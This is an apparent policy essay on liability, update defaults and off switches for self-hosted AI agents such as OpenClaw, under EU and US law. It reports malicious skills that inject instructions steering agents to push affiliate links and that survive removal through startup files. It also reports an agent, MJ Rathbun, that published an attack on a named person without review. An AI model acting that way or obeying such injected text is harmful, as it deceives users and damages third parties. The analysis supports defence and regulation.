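The best-known evidence that people keep default settings comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Of those employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up themselves, although both groups were offered the same plan and were free to choose.

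By early 2022, Google had automatically turned on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at login, for more than 150 million people. It reported that break-ins to those accounts fell by half.

A similar effect could reduce the number of agents that are never patched, which urging operators to hurry could not do. In an invented example with 100,000 copies of a framework, half of the operators without automatic updates never install a fix. If the updater is off by default and 20,000 operators turn it on, 40,000 copies stay vulnerable indefinitely. If it is on by default and 10,000 operators turn it off, 5,000 copies stay vulnerable.

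Scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw gateways open to the internet despite a local-only default, which suggests that requiring secure defaults may not be enough to prevent exposure. The default may still have helped, since far more gateways might have been exposed without it. But anyone who repackages the software or writes a popular installation guide can replace a safe default for everyone who uses their version or instructions.

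### Costs and gaps

The Act avoids the injustice of fining volunteers for flaws in software they give away. But a programmer who charges even a few euros for an enhanced version may take on five years of security work and a good deal of paperwork. The authorities can't fine the smallest businesses for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the other duties still apply. Some programmers may decide not to charge, which would leave their projects with less money for maintenance. Companies may also send volunteers long lists of security questions, although the Act doesn't oblige volunteers to answer.

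The main requirements don't apply to products already on the market before December 11, 2027, unless the maker substantially modifies them after that. A security fix usually doesn't count as a substantial modification, but a new feature that increases the risk can. Even then, according to Orrick, the maker doesn't have to bring all of an older product up to the new standard.

This exemption will probably matter more for cameras than for agents, because an actively developed agent is likely to change substantially within months. But an operator who never updates will keep the old version and its default. The Act also lets makers keep archives of old versions, provided they warn users about the risks. Some users will presumably ignore the warning, given how often people installed outdated copies of Ollama.

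The EU has a good way to regulate cameras and routers whose makers it cannot easily reach. An importer must check that a product complies before selling it, and a company that sells a foreign camera under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties. California, by contrast, exempts companies that only buy a device and add their brand.

Downloaded software may have no importer, and a developer outside Europe who sells an agent to Europeans may have no office or assets there for an authority to act against, even though the developer has the same duties as a European company. The European Union does not treat a site as a distributor just because it hosts software, so GitHub and npm wouldn't normally have to check what they host. Authorities can order a seller to withdraw a dangerous product, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already installed.

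Anyone who substantially changes a product and supplies the result commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. People who modify a copy for their own use have no such duties. These duties won't cover most skills either, because many of their authors are volunteers and the operator adds the skills later.

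When an agent rewrites its own code, nobody supplies a new product. A company that sold the agent should have considered the possibility of such rewriting in its risk assessment, but nobody was required to do so if the operator downloaded the agent from a volunteer.

Compulsory updates would reach more machines than optional ones, but they would also force people to accept a bad release or an attack through the update channel. The EU's approach seems a reasonable compromise because updates are on by default and anyone who objects can turn them off. Keeping security fixes separate from new features also gives people less reason to object, since they can keep their agent secure without accepting other changes to it.

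Letting people opt out of updates means that some will then forget about their agents. The Act judges a product as if its user had installed the necessary updates, so the maker is not at fault when the user refuses them. It also places no duties on the operators of private agents. They can turn off every update and open the gateway to the internet without breaking its rules, even if a hijacked agent then harms somebody else.

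## Who is liable when an outdated agent causes harm

An operator who breaks no product rule can still be liable for harm the agent causes, and the prospect of paying may make people more careful. From December 9, 2026, new European rules will make it easier for victims to claim against companies that sell faulty software. But the rules exempt volunteers who give software away, and they don't cover people who run an agent at home. Someone harmed by an agent run at home has to find the operator, show that the operator was careless, and hope that the operator can pay.

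### Five possible defendants

Under fault liability, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show carelessness. If a kettle explodes, its maker may have to pay even if it tested the kettle thoroughly. In product cases, though, the victim still has to show that the product was defective.

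Suppose attackers take over an outdated agent and use it to delete a stranger's files. The attackers are most to blame, but victims rarely find them. Five other parties contributed to the harm, and each has a defense against the victim's claim.

| Party | The victim's complaint | The likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model carried out a destructive command | An attacker sent the command through somebody else's program |
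| Maintainer | The framework had a flaw | A free fix was available |
| Skill author | The skill gave the agent access to the files | The skill worked as described, and the operator chose to add it |
| Hosting company | The agent ran on its server | It did not know the agent was out of date |
| Operator | The operator never installed the fix | Nobody at home can follow hundreds of security notices |

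A court could accept all five answers. Even if it would reject one, the victim might need lawyers and technical experts to show which one, and the case could easily cost more than the files were worth.

Many legal systems ease this problem with joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of the liable parties. That party then has to recover the others' shares from them. This helps when some of the liable parties are bankrupt or missing, but not when none of the five parties is liable.

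### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable when defective products harm people. It applies to products placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9," which would have left products released that day under neither law. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

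The 1985 law still governs older products, and it was unclear whether software counted as a product under that law. Copies that operators never update may therefore fall under the old law, even though they are the most likely to have known flaws.

The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It can therefore cover a hosted model, which the Cyber Resilience Act mostly doesn't. Source code on its own counts as information and is not a product.

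A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary security update, that was within the maker's control. A maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but the Cyber Resilience Act usually requires only about five years of support. A company that stops fixing an agent in year five could therefore still face a claim in year seven.

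The directive does not itself oblige anyone to supply updates. Recital 31, part of the introduction to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, explains that the Act contains the duty to provide security updates, and that the directive can make the maker pay if a lack of those updates causes damage.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, charging a price or requiring personal data for advertising makes the supply commercial. If a company builds a volunteer's framework into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the framework.

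According to the introductory text of the European Union's directive, a company is responsible for a third party's component, such as an add-on, if it authorises the component or presents it as part of the product. Making it possible to add a component isn't enough. A company that sold an agent with ten approved skills would therefore be liable for those ten, but probably not for one that the operator found on ClawHub.

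**Damage.** Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything they use only for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they use it for professional purposes. *Software providers look exposed to mass claims in the EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that software companies feared this would lead to mass claims after cyberattacks. But if an attacker copies someone's photos and leaves the originals alone, no data has been destroyed or corrupted, so the victim has to rely on privacy law instead.

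The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The company can contest any of these presumptions.

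Disclosure may help less with self-hosted agents than with hosted ones, because defendants can disclose only evidence they have. A self-hosted agent's logs are on the operator's disk. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun deleted the machine that held the agent's files, and a court could not have blamed the software's maker for failing to produce them.

People generally cannot sue a company directly under an EU directive until their country has written it into national law. In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and those in Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were already before parliament. Seven more had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

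The national laws should be nearly identical, but the directive leaves some choices open. For example, most countries, though not Finland, let a maker escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for easing the burden of proof, which Reed Smith thinks may conflict with the directive.

### The neighbour's photographs

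Suppose two neighbours in a country that has adopted the directive share a storage drive, and one of them runs an agent that can reach it. In March 2028, the publisher of the agent framework fixes a serious flaw. In May, an attacker uses that flaw to take over the agent and delete everything on the drive. The other neighbour pays a recovery company €2,000 to restore family photographs and €1,500 to restore business invoices.

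The directive could cover the €2,000 but not the €1,500 for the invoices, which are professional data. If the neighbour could have downloaded the photographs again free of charge, there would be no financial loss to compensate. National law determines whether the neighbour can also claim for distress.

| Who supplied the framework | What happened before the attack | Who may owe the €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
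| A company that sells it | The operator ignored the fix | Possibly the company, and the operator if careless |
| A company using a volunteer's code | The volunteer fixed the flaw but the company didn't pass on the fix | The company |
| A volunteer who gives it away | The operator ignored the fix | The operator, if careless |
| A company that sells it | The operator had rewritten the part the attacker used | The operator, if careless |

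The first case is the hardest. If the flaw was in the program when the company sold it, the company can't say that the defect arose later. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw while it controlled the product, but the fact that somebody did discover it weakens that argument. Nor can it reduce what it owes the neighbour by blaming the attacker or the operator, because other people's acts and omissions don't reduce a maker's liability to the victim. The victim's own fault can reduce that liability, so if the operator's photographs were on the drive too, the operator might recover less than the neighbour, or nothing.

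The company has a better defence if the agent was safe when sold and became unsafe later, perhaps because somebody invented a new way to break its encryption. In that case, the defect is the missing update. The introductory text of the European Union's law says the maker should not be liable if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

Courts will have to decide which description fits a typical flaw. The company could argue that people are entitled to expect an agent to be safe only if its owner keeps it up to date. The directive gives this some support, because under it the release of a fix does not by itself prove that the older version was defective. The neighbour could reply that the company had left automatic updates off by default. The Cyber Resilience Act generally prohibits this in consumer products, so a court might presume that the agent was defective.

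If the operator had rewritten the vulnerable part of the code, the company could probably show that the defect arose later and outside its control. Its defence would be much weaker if the operator had changed only how the agent writes emails and the attacker had exploited the original flaw. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, altering a copy for use at home does not make the operator a manufacturer. Someone who substantially changes an agent and then sells it is liable, except for damage caused by parts they did not change.

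According to the introductory text of the European Union's directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Victims can cite this if the company behind a self-rewriting agent argues that it never wrote the code the agent was running. It doesn't help victims of free agent software, because the directive doesn't cover the software's maintainer, however the agent behaves.

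### Why an attack on someone's reputation is different

The directive would not have helped Scott Shambaugh when MJ Rathbun published its attack on him, because reputation is not on the list of protected interests. Its introductory text adds that purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so someone who lost a job over an agent's false accusations could not claim the lost salary under the directive.

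A victim whose psychological harm amounted to a medical illness could have a claim, but they would still need to identify a commercial supplier and show a defect. OpenClaw did not obviously malfunction when it published a blog post, and its operator had instructed it, in a personality file, not to back down.

The usual remedy is a defamation claim. In the United States, this generally requires a false statement of fact, so calling someone insecure would probably count as opinion, while inventing details about their conduct might not. A private person must usually also show at least negligence, which here could mean carelessly letting an agent publish claims about a named person without anyone reading them first. MJ Rathbun's operator had often told the agent to reply without asking, which might have strengthened a claim by Shambaugh, who would still have needed the operator's name to sue.

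### Negligence and consumer protection in the United States

An American neighbour could sue the operator for negligence. Judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose an update takes an hour that the operator values at $30, and it would remove a 1% chance of doing $5,000 of damage. The expected damage is $50, so skipping the update is negligent. Now suppose the update also has a 10% chance of breaking the agent, which would cost $400 to repair. The precaution then costs $70 on average, and skipping it is no longer negligent. Less disruptive security updates would therefore make it easier to hold operators responsible for ignoring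 them.

The operator could also argue that the attacker caused the damage. That defense doesn't always work, and it is weaker if the attack was foreseeable, as attacks through published flaws usually are. But it isn't settled how far private individuals owe strangers a duty to keep their home computers secure, or whether deleted files count as damaged property.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2016, it settled a case against ASUS over flaws that had let intruders reach storage devices connected to more than 12,900 customers' routers. According to the FTC, the routers' update check often reported that the software was up to date when it was not. ASUS agreed to 20 years of independent security audits.

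The FTC had more difficulty with D-Link, which it sued in 2017 over insecure routers and cameras. A judge dismissed the claim that the poor security was itself unfair to consumers, because the FTC had not identified any consumer who had actually been harmed. Some claims about misleading advertising survived, and D-Link settled in 2019 by agreeing to a security programme with outside assessments.

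Neither settlement compensated customers. The cases also relied heavily on what the companies had promised, so they are less useful against a developer who openly warns people about the risks, as Peter Steinberger did with early versions of OpenClaw. A misleading update check in an agent that a company sells would match these cases much more closely.

### Bills that would change who pays

Several American proposals would make developers easier to sue. One is the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among the most comprehensive proposals so far, though it was still a discussion draft in early December. When its sponsors released an outline in November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman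 Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasised civil penalties and states' freedom to pass stronger laws.

This could help if a model deleted the neighbour's files without anyone asking it to. It would be less useful after a hijacking, because the model would be carrying out an attacker's command and the flaw would be in the framework. It might also cover an unprompted attack on someone's reputation, if the final text includes that kind of harm. The victim would then have to show which model wrote the attack, and MJ Rathbun switched between several.

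In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model law for US states that treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, unless somebody else has substantially altered the model. It also allows joint and several liability along the supply chain. The institute's second model law would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but it would not cover smaller harms such as a neighbour's lost photographs.

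The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. The text from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a "deployer" to include people who use an AI system for their own purposes. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer may be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. Someone running an agent at home could therefore have to pay for the developer's mistake. They could try to recover the money from the developer, but the same insolvency or lack of jurisdiction would stand in the way.

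Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would put a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Other bills would reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of frontier models from liability for certain critical harms, provided the developers had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety protocols. A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would also offer developers a conditional shield in return for transparency about their models (VentureBeat, 2025). Such shields would leave more victims dependent on the operator for compensation.

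### Should operators pay?

The operator decides which files the agent can reach, benefits from its work and is the only person who can install an update on a self-hosted machine. If operators had to pay for the damage, they would have a reason to consider other people when setting up an agent. Under strict liability, victims also would not have to argue about how much an ordinary person should know about security. German law already holds pet owners strictly liable. The keeper of a pet dog, for example, must pay when it injures someone, even if the keeper was careful.

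But a dog owner knows that dogs bite, whereas someone who installs an agent to sort email may have no idea that it can damage a neighbour's drive. Strict liability would also make careful operators pay for attacks that no available update could have prevented. This would give them a financial reason to switch to agents on a company's servers, where the company shares the risk, and those who switched would lose the privacy and control that led them to self-host.

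In Europe, claims against private operators depend mainly on national fault rules. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps and the case for a new attempt with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

One compromise would be to presume that operators were careless if they had turned off automatic security updates and a fix for a serious flaw had been available for a month. Operators who left updates on would not be liable unless they had been careless in some other way. People could follow this rule without reading security notices. However, it would be unfair to operators of software like OpenClaw unless the maintainers first turned automatic security updates on by default.

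### Should maintainers pay?

A maintainer can fix a flaw once for every user and chooses the defaults that most people keep. Some free projects, including OpenClaw, also have wealthy backers, so a victim might reasonably ask why the project is not liable when a neighbour who ran the agent and has no savings is.

The main difficulty with holding maintainers liable is that those who charge nothing have no income to pay claims with. Suppose a framework has 100,000 users, and each year one copy in 10,000 causes €2,000 of damage. The ten claims would total €20,000 a year. A company could cover this by adding 20 cents to each user's annual price. A volunteer would have to find the €20,000 or stop publishing the software.

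Making volunteer maintainers liable for damage could end the updates that liability is meant to encourage. If a maintainer quit, existing copies would keep running and nobody would fix the next flaw. Maintainers have reason to take legal threats seriously, since American prosecutors have charged developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. Liability would probably discourage careful people first, because they are the most likely to read the law and worry about it.

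The directive's exclusion of non-commercial software seems right for this reason, but it also leaves a well-funded foundation with no more liability than a student. A law could instead make foundations above a certain income liable for ignoring serious flaws reported to them. This would be fault liability, so a foundation that responded promptly would owe nothing. Companies might then give foundations less money, or pay maintainers directly to keep a foundation's income below the threshold.

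Small companies need some protection too. Under the directive, a small software firm can agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer won't pass on the cost of claims over the small firm's component. This makes it less risky for the small firm to sell its software to the manufacturer, and victims can still sue either company.

### Compulsory insurance and operators who can't pay

Even if an operator is liable, a victim can recover little from one who has no money. Governments address this problem by requiring drivers to have insurance, and several German states require it of dog owners. An insurer for agents could charge less if automatic updates were on, or refuse to cover an agent whose software no longer had a maintainer. The insurer would have a financial reason to check for both, while neighbours and the government lack the means to check every home computer.

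Insurers would find it difficult to set the price because they have little experience of the damage agents cause, and the damage may come all at once. In the example with 100,000 copies, a normal year brings €20,000 in claims. If attackers exploited a single flaw to destroy files through 5% of the copies, claims would reach €10 million, as much as in 500 normal years. Insurers can predict car accidents much better because they mostly happen independently. An insurer could cap what it pays after a single attack, but many victims would then receive only part of their losses.

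Enforcing an insurance requirement would be harder still. The police can use a car's number plate to check whether it is insured, but an agent on a home computer has no equivalent, and a person who runs one anonymously is unlikely to buy insurance. A government would need some kind of registration to find uninsured operators, and everyone else would lose some privacy as a result. For a small agent that only turns on lights, the paperwork might be more of a burden than the risk justifies. The requirement could instead apply only to businesses, or to agents that handle other people's money or data.

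A compensation fund would pay victims whom insurance doesn't cover. EU countries already have funds that pay people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. The directive also lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when the parties liable for a defective product can't pay or no longer exist. A government could set up a separate fund for damage from free software and finance it with a levy on companies that sell agents or hosted models.

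Those companies would object that they were paying for software they did not make and operators they could not supervise. Motor insurance has the same unfairness, since insured drivers help pay for the harm uninsured drivers cause. Fraud would be a more serious problem, because two neighbours could stage the loss of some files and blame an agent that nobody could trace. The fund might have to demand technical evidence and exclude small losses, which would rule out many families who had lost photographs. The fund could also compensate an anonymous operator's victims but be unable to stop the agent from harming more people.

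## Off switches in software that people run themselves

The maker of a self-hosted agent could build an off switch into the software before anyone installs it. Makers of browsers and e-book readers have done this for years, using three designs: a command sent to each copy, a list that each copy checks, and a permission that lapses unless the copy renews it. All three rely on code on the owner's machine to stop the software, so an owner who can edit that code can remove the switch.

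### A command to each copy

The maker builds a public key into every copy of the program. Each copy can use this key to check the maker's signature, which only someone with the matching private key can produce. To stop the copies, the maker signs a command and puts it on its server, which each copy contacts regularly. Each copy then downloads the command, checks the signature and shuts down.

In July 2009, Amazon remotely deleted editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-book readers and refunded the price, after a publisher had sold them without holding the American rights. One student who had been making notes on *1984* for a school assignment kept the notes but lost the pages they referred to. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised, and the company later settled a lawsuit over the deletions.

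When Amazon remotely deleted a book from Kindles, a device with its wireless connection switched off kept the book until it reconnected. An agent would likewise keep running as long as it could not receive the shutdown command.

### A list that each copy checks

A maker can instead publish a signed list of programs that should not run. Each copy of the maker's software downloads the list periodically and disables any installed program that matches. Firefox does this with add-ons, small programs that block advertisements or manage tabs, for example. Its maker, Mozilla, needs to know how to identify a malicious add-on, but not who has installed it. If the network fails, Firefox keeps using its last copy of the list, so add-ons that Mozilla has listed since then keep running.

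A blocklist is easy to evade if a malicious program can change its name. Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019) gives blocklisting as one reason for requiring add-ons to carry a digital signature. On February 3, 2026, ClawHub, OpenClaw's site for sharing skills, removed a malicious skill called "clawhub", which had 7,743 downloads. Later that day, a researcher found a renamed version, "clawdhub1", still available (Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026)).

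### What happens to skills already installed

OpenClaw checks ClawHub's records of malicious skills mainly when an operator installs or updates a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* documentation, as of October 2026 the software does not download community skills that ClawHub has marked as malicious. An operator can also run a command to check an installed skill against ClawHub's verdict, but must run another command and confirm the deletion to remove it. The documentation describes no way for ClawHub to delete or disable an installed skill remotely.

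Operators can also "pin" a skill so that updates never change it, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*. This protects them from a bad update but also keeps an old flaw in place. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that skills removed from ClawHub remained in a public GitHub copy of its database, which many people were cloning.

A malicious skill's author may have more control over installed copies than ClawHub does. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a skill called money-radar that offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, the skill fetched a list of products from the author's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that could earn the author a commission. The author could change the recommendations by editing that list. ClawHub deleted the skill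 after Unit 42 reported it, but that would not have stopped installed copies from fetching the list.

Even a remote delete button might not be enough to stop a malicious skill. Unit 42 reports that some early malicious skills set up scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attacker after the skill was gone. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a skill can also survive removal by adding lines to the instruction files that an agent reads at startup. The agent cannot tell these lines from ones its owner wrote.

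An agent can also rebuild a skill from leftovers such as old transcripts and cached files. *OBLIVION* (2026) tested defences against this. One, Task Shield, blocked every attack but failed every test of usefulness in the second phase of the experiment. Another, ClawGuard, passed those tests but let 45.5% of attacks succeed. An off switch for skills would therefore have to remove these leftovers too, which could mean searching the owner's notes.

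### A permission that lapses

In the third design, the maker gives each copy a signed permission with an expiry date. The copy requests a new permission before the old one expires, and stops if it doesn't get one. The maker can stop a copy, even one that is offline, by not renewing its permission, but it can also stop every copy by accident if it fails to issue renewals.

In May 2019, an expired Mozilla certificate disabled ad blockers, password managers and other Firefox add-ons for millions of people. Firefox accepts an add-on only if it can trace the add-on's signature back to a master key that Mozilla keeps offline. For nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons, that trace went through a single certificate, which expired early on May 4. Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, at a different time for each user, so add-ons stopped working for more and more people over the following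 hours.

Mozilla's staff knew the certificate was about to expire and had already made a replacement. But Saint-Andre and Miller explain that the team managing signatures believed Firefox ignored expiry dates, which was true of one kind of certificate but not this one. Nobody had tested how the browser would behave on future dates, according to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019).

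The repair took longer because an engineer had to drive to the secure location that held the master key, and because the first attempts at a new certificate were wrong. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) reports that the company began sending a fix in less than nine hours and that most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Mozilla sent the fix through a system meant for research studies, so it did not reach people who had opted out of studies or data collection. People with much older versions had to install a fix by hand, and some users permanently lost data stored by their add-ons.

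The outage also affected Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need anonymity. It disabled NoScript, an add-on that protects them from hostile web pages. The Tor Project told users they could restore NoScript by temporarily turning off the signature check, which was itself a protection.

### Why website certificates expire sooner

Websites have moved from revocation lists towards permissions that expire. A website's certificate confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but news of the revocation then has to reach browsers. Browsers at first downloaded lists of revoked certificates, but these grew too long, so browsers later checked certificates with the issuer one at a time.

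When a certificate's issuer did not answer a revocation check, most browsers loaded the page anyway, because otherwise one company's outage could have blocked thousands of sites. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can usually also block the browser's request to the issuer. The check therefore tended to fail when people needed it most, and in 2012 Google's Chrome largely replaced it with a short list of important revocations.

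Browser makers and issuers have since agreed to shorten the maximum life of certificates. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. If a theft is equally likely at any point in a certificate's life, the thief can use the key for half that life on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the 2029 limit.

The expiry date on a website's certificate works even if the site's owner is uncooperative, because the visitor's browser checks it. An agent that checks its own permission is more like a website that decides for itself whether its certificate has expired. To stop a determined operator, somebody else has to do the checking, such as a bank that turns away agents with lapsed credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes contracts under which revoking an agent's authority would also cancel the credentials of any agents it had created,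 without their cooperation. It also describes an NVIDIA hardware design that monitors an agent from outside the machine's software and, according to NVIDIA, can quarantine it within milliseconds, but someone running an agent at home would have to choose to install such hardware.

### Geer's choice between management and death

Dan Geer, who wanted companies to release the code of software they abandon, also thinks that devices nobody can reach should have a built-in end date. In the same 2014 keynote, whose text is on Kill Screen, he argues that if small computers built into other equipment cannot be managed remotely, nobody can repair a flaw found years later, because there are too many devices and some are impossible to find. If they can be managed remotely, he says, a skilled attacker will take over the management system and use it to stay in control unnoticed.

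Geer proposes that a device without remote management must stop working by a fixed date, and that a device with remote management must be able to refuse a command. He said in CRN's *Internet Security Luminary Calls For Reducing Digital Dependence* that such devices "cannot be immortal and unfixable."

In *Fwd*, a mailing-list reply, Leichter (2015) predicted that owners would call built-in permanent shutdown a scam to make them replace devices that still worked, and that they would often be right. Such shutdowns would also create a lot of electronic waste, and a device that controls heating or medical equipment could stop at a dangerous moment.

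The first two objections are weaker for agents, because the owner of an expired agent can keep the computer and download a new version for free. The messaging app Signal already uses end dates, and each version stops working about three months after its release unless the user updates. But an end date is fair only while somebody is releasing new versions. If OpenClaw's maintainers quit, the end date would stop every unmodified copy, including those doing no harm. A maintainer could avoid this by preparing a last release without the end date and leaving it with someone who would publish it if the project closed.

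### How each design fails

| Design | The network fails | A thief steals the signing key | The operator deletes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The copy keeps running | The thief can stop every copy that connects | The copy ignores all commands |
| List | The copy relies on an old list | The thief can block good programs and unblock bad ones | The copy runs anything |
| Lapse | The copy stops when its permission runs out | The thief can keep bad copies running | The copy never stops |

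The lapse design is the only one in which someone who steals the key can't stop anybody's agent without also blocking renewals. But the maker must then replace the stolen key, and copies that don't receive the new one in time will stop.

### An example with 100,000 agents

Suppose a framework has 100,000 copies, and each needs a permission that lasts seven days. Of these copies, 70,000 are unmodified and online, and renew their permission every day. Another 20,000 are unmodified but often offline, with a 30% chance of connecting on any given day. The owners of the last 10,000 have altered the software to skip the check.

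The maker discovers a dangerous flaw and stops renewing permissions for that version. The 70,000 online agents stop after about six days. The 20,000 often-offline agents stop at different times during the week, depending on when they last connected. After seven days, only the 10,000 altered agents are still running.

If half of all owners would never have installed a fix, the switch cuts the number of vulnerable agents in use from 50,000 to at most 10,000. Most owners who had forgotten about their agents would either notice and update them or leave them off. But a week is slow, given that the details of OpenClaw's worst flaw became public within days of the fix in January 2026. A maker could add a list that online agents check every few hours, and rely on the lapse for agents that are offline.

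The switch also stops agents when nothing is wrong. An often-offline agent stops if it has not connected for the whole length of its permission, so the number stopped by mistake on an ordinary day is

20,000 × 0.7^*d*

where *d* is the length of the permission in days.

| Length of permission | Online agents stop within | Agents stopped by mistake on an ordinary day | Agents that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
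| 1 day | 1 day | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | about 1,650 | 10,000 |
| 14 days | 14 days | about 140 | 10,000 |

The formula treats each day as independent, so it probably understates the problem for places that lose their connection for weeks at a time. Mistaken shutdowns would also mainly affect people who run the model on their own machine, because a fully local agent could have kept working offline, while one that uses a hosted model can do little without a connection. If the maker's own server failed for more than a week, all 90,000 unmodified agents would stop.

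No choice of length reduces the figures in the last column. In practice they would probably grow, because every mistaken stop gives owners a reason to remove the check, and someone could publish an altered version for others to copy. The switch is therefore much more effective with careless owners than with those determined to avoid it. Attackers who had already taken over an agent could also remove the check, so the switch is more useful before a hijacking than after one.

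### Who should hold the key?

An off switch for 90,000 agents gives its holder a lot of power, and the holder may change. OpenClaw was about three months old when its founder began handing it to a foundation, and any key to an off switch would presumably have gone with it. Geer asked in 2014 who would get the keys if a company that issues certificates went bankrupt. If nobody got the key to an off switch, agents whose permissions last seven days would all stop within a week. If a creditor got it, the creditor could sell it to the highest bidder.

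Makers can reduce the danger by dividing the key among several people. Suppose five people each hold a part, any three can act together, and each part has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets three parts is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. Dividing the key can also make an emergency stop more reliable. If each person can respond within an hour 80% of the time, at least three of the five can do so 94% of the time.

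The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) already has a master key that works roughly like this. At least three of seven volunteers from different countries must attend a broadcast ceremony before anyone can use it. But with permission that expires unless renewed, every agent could stop because three of the five people refused to sign renewals or were in prison.

Dividing the key among several people achieves little if one person can publish updates alone. Whoever controls automatic updates can stop every copy that installs them by releasing a version that does nothing, so releases should have the same protections as the key. This power is more limited in OpenClaw, because its users install updates manually.

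Governments may also try to use the switch. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, from its store after the Justice Department demanded it. People who had already installed the app could keep it. Steve Jobs had confirmed in 2008 that Apple could disable apps on customers' phones, so officials could have asked Apple to disable the installed copies too. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 shows that a company may have to obey at once. Key holders in several countries would be harder to compel than one company. The risk of such orders is a strong argument against building a switch for whole agents, since a maker cannot be forced to use a power it does not have. Bitcoin's developers gave up a key that let them send warnings to everyone's software.

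### Grounds, notice and appeal

Amazon's settlement over the deleted books is a useful starting point for deciding when a maker may use its off switch. The company agreed to delete books from American customers' Kindles only if the customer consented, wanted a refund or had not paid, if a court or regulator ordered it, or if it needed to protect the customer or the network from harmful code. Under these rules, Amazon could not have deleted *1984* just because a publisher lacked the rights.

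The events that should trigger a kill switch are harder to list for agents than for other software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that somebody must specify these events in advance, and that agents will often act in situations nobody foresaw. A maker could reserve the right to stop anything "harmful", but that could include an agent that criticises the maker. It seems better to let the maker use the switch only against malicious skills and flaws that attackers are already using, and leave other cases to courts, although some harmful agents would then run for longer.

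ClawHub already has procedures for warning and banning people who publish skills. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says the site checks daily for signs of abuse and can send an automatic warning. If the signs persist after a deadline, the site may ban the account automatically, and the publisher can appeal through a form. The site does not promise a warning before acting on obvious abuse. Moderators can record their reasons in an audit log.

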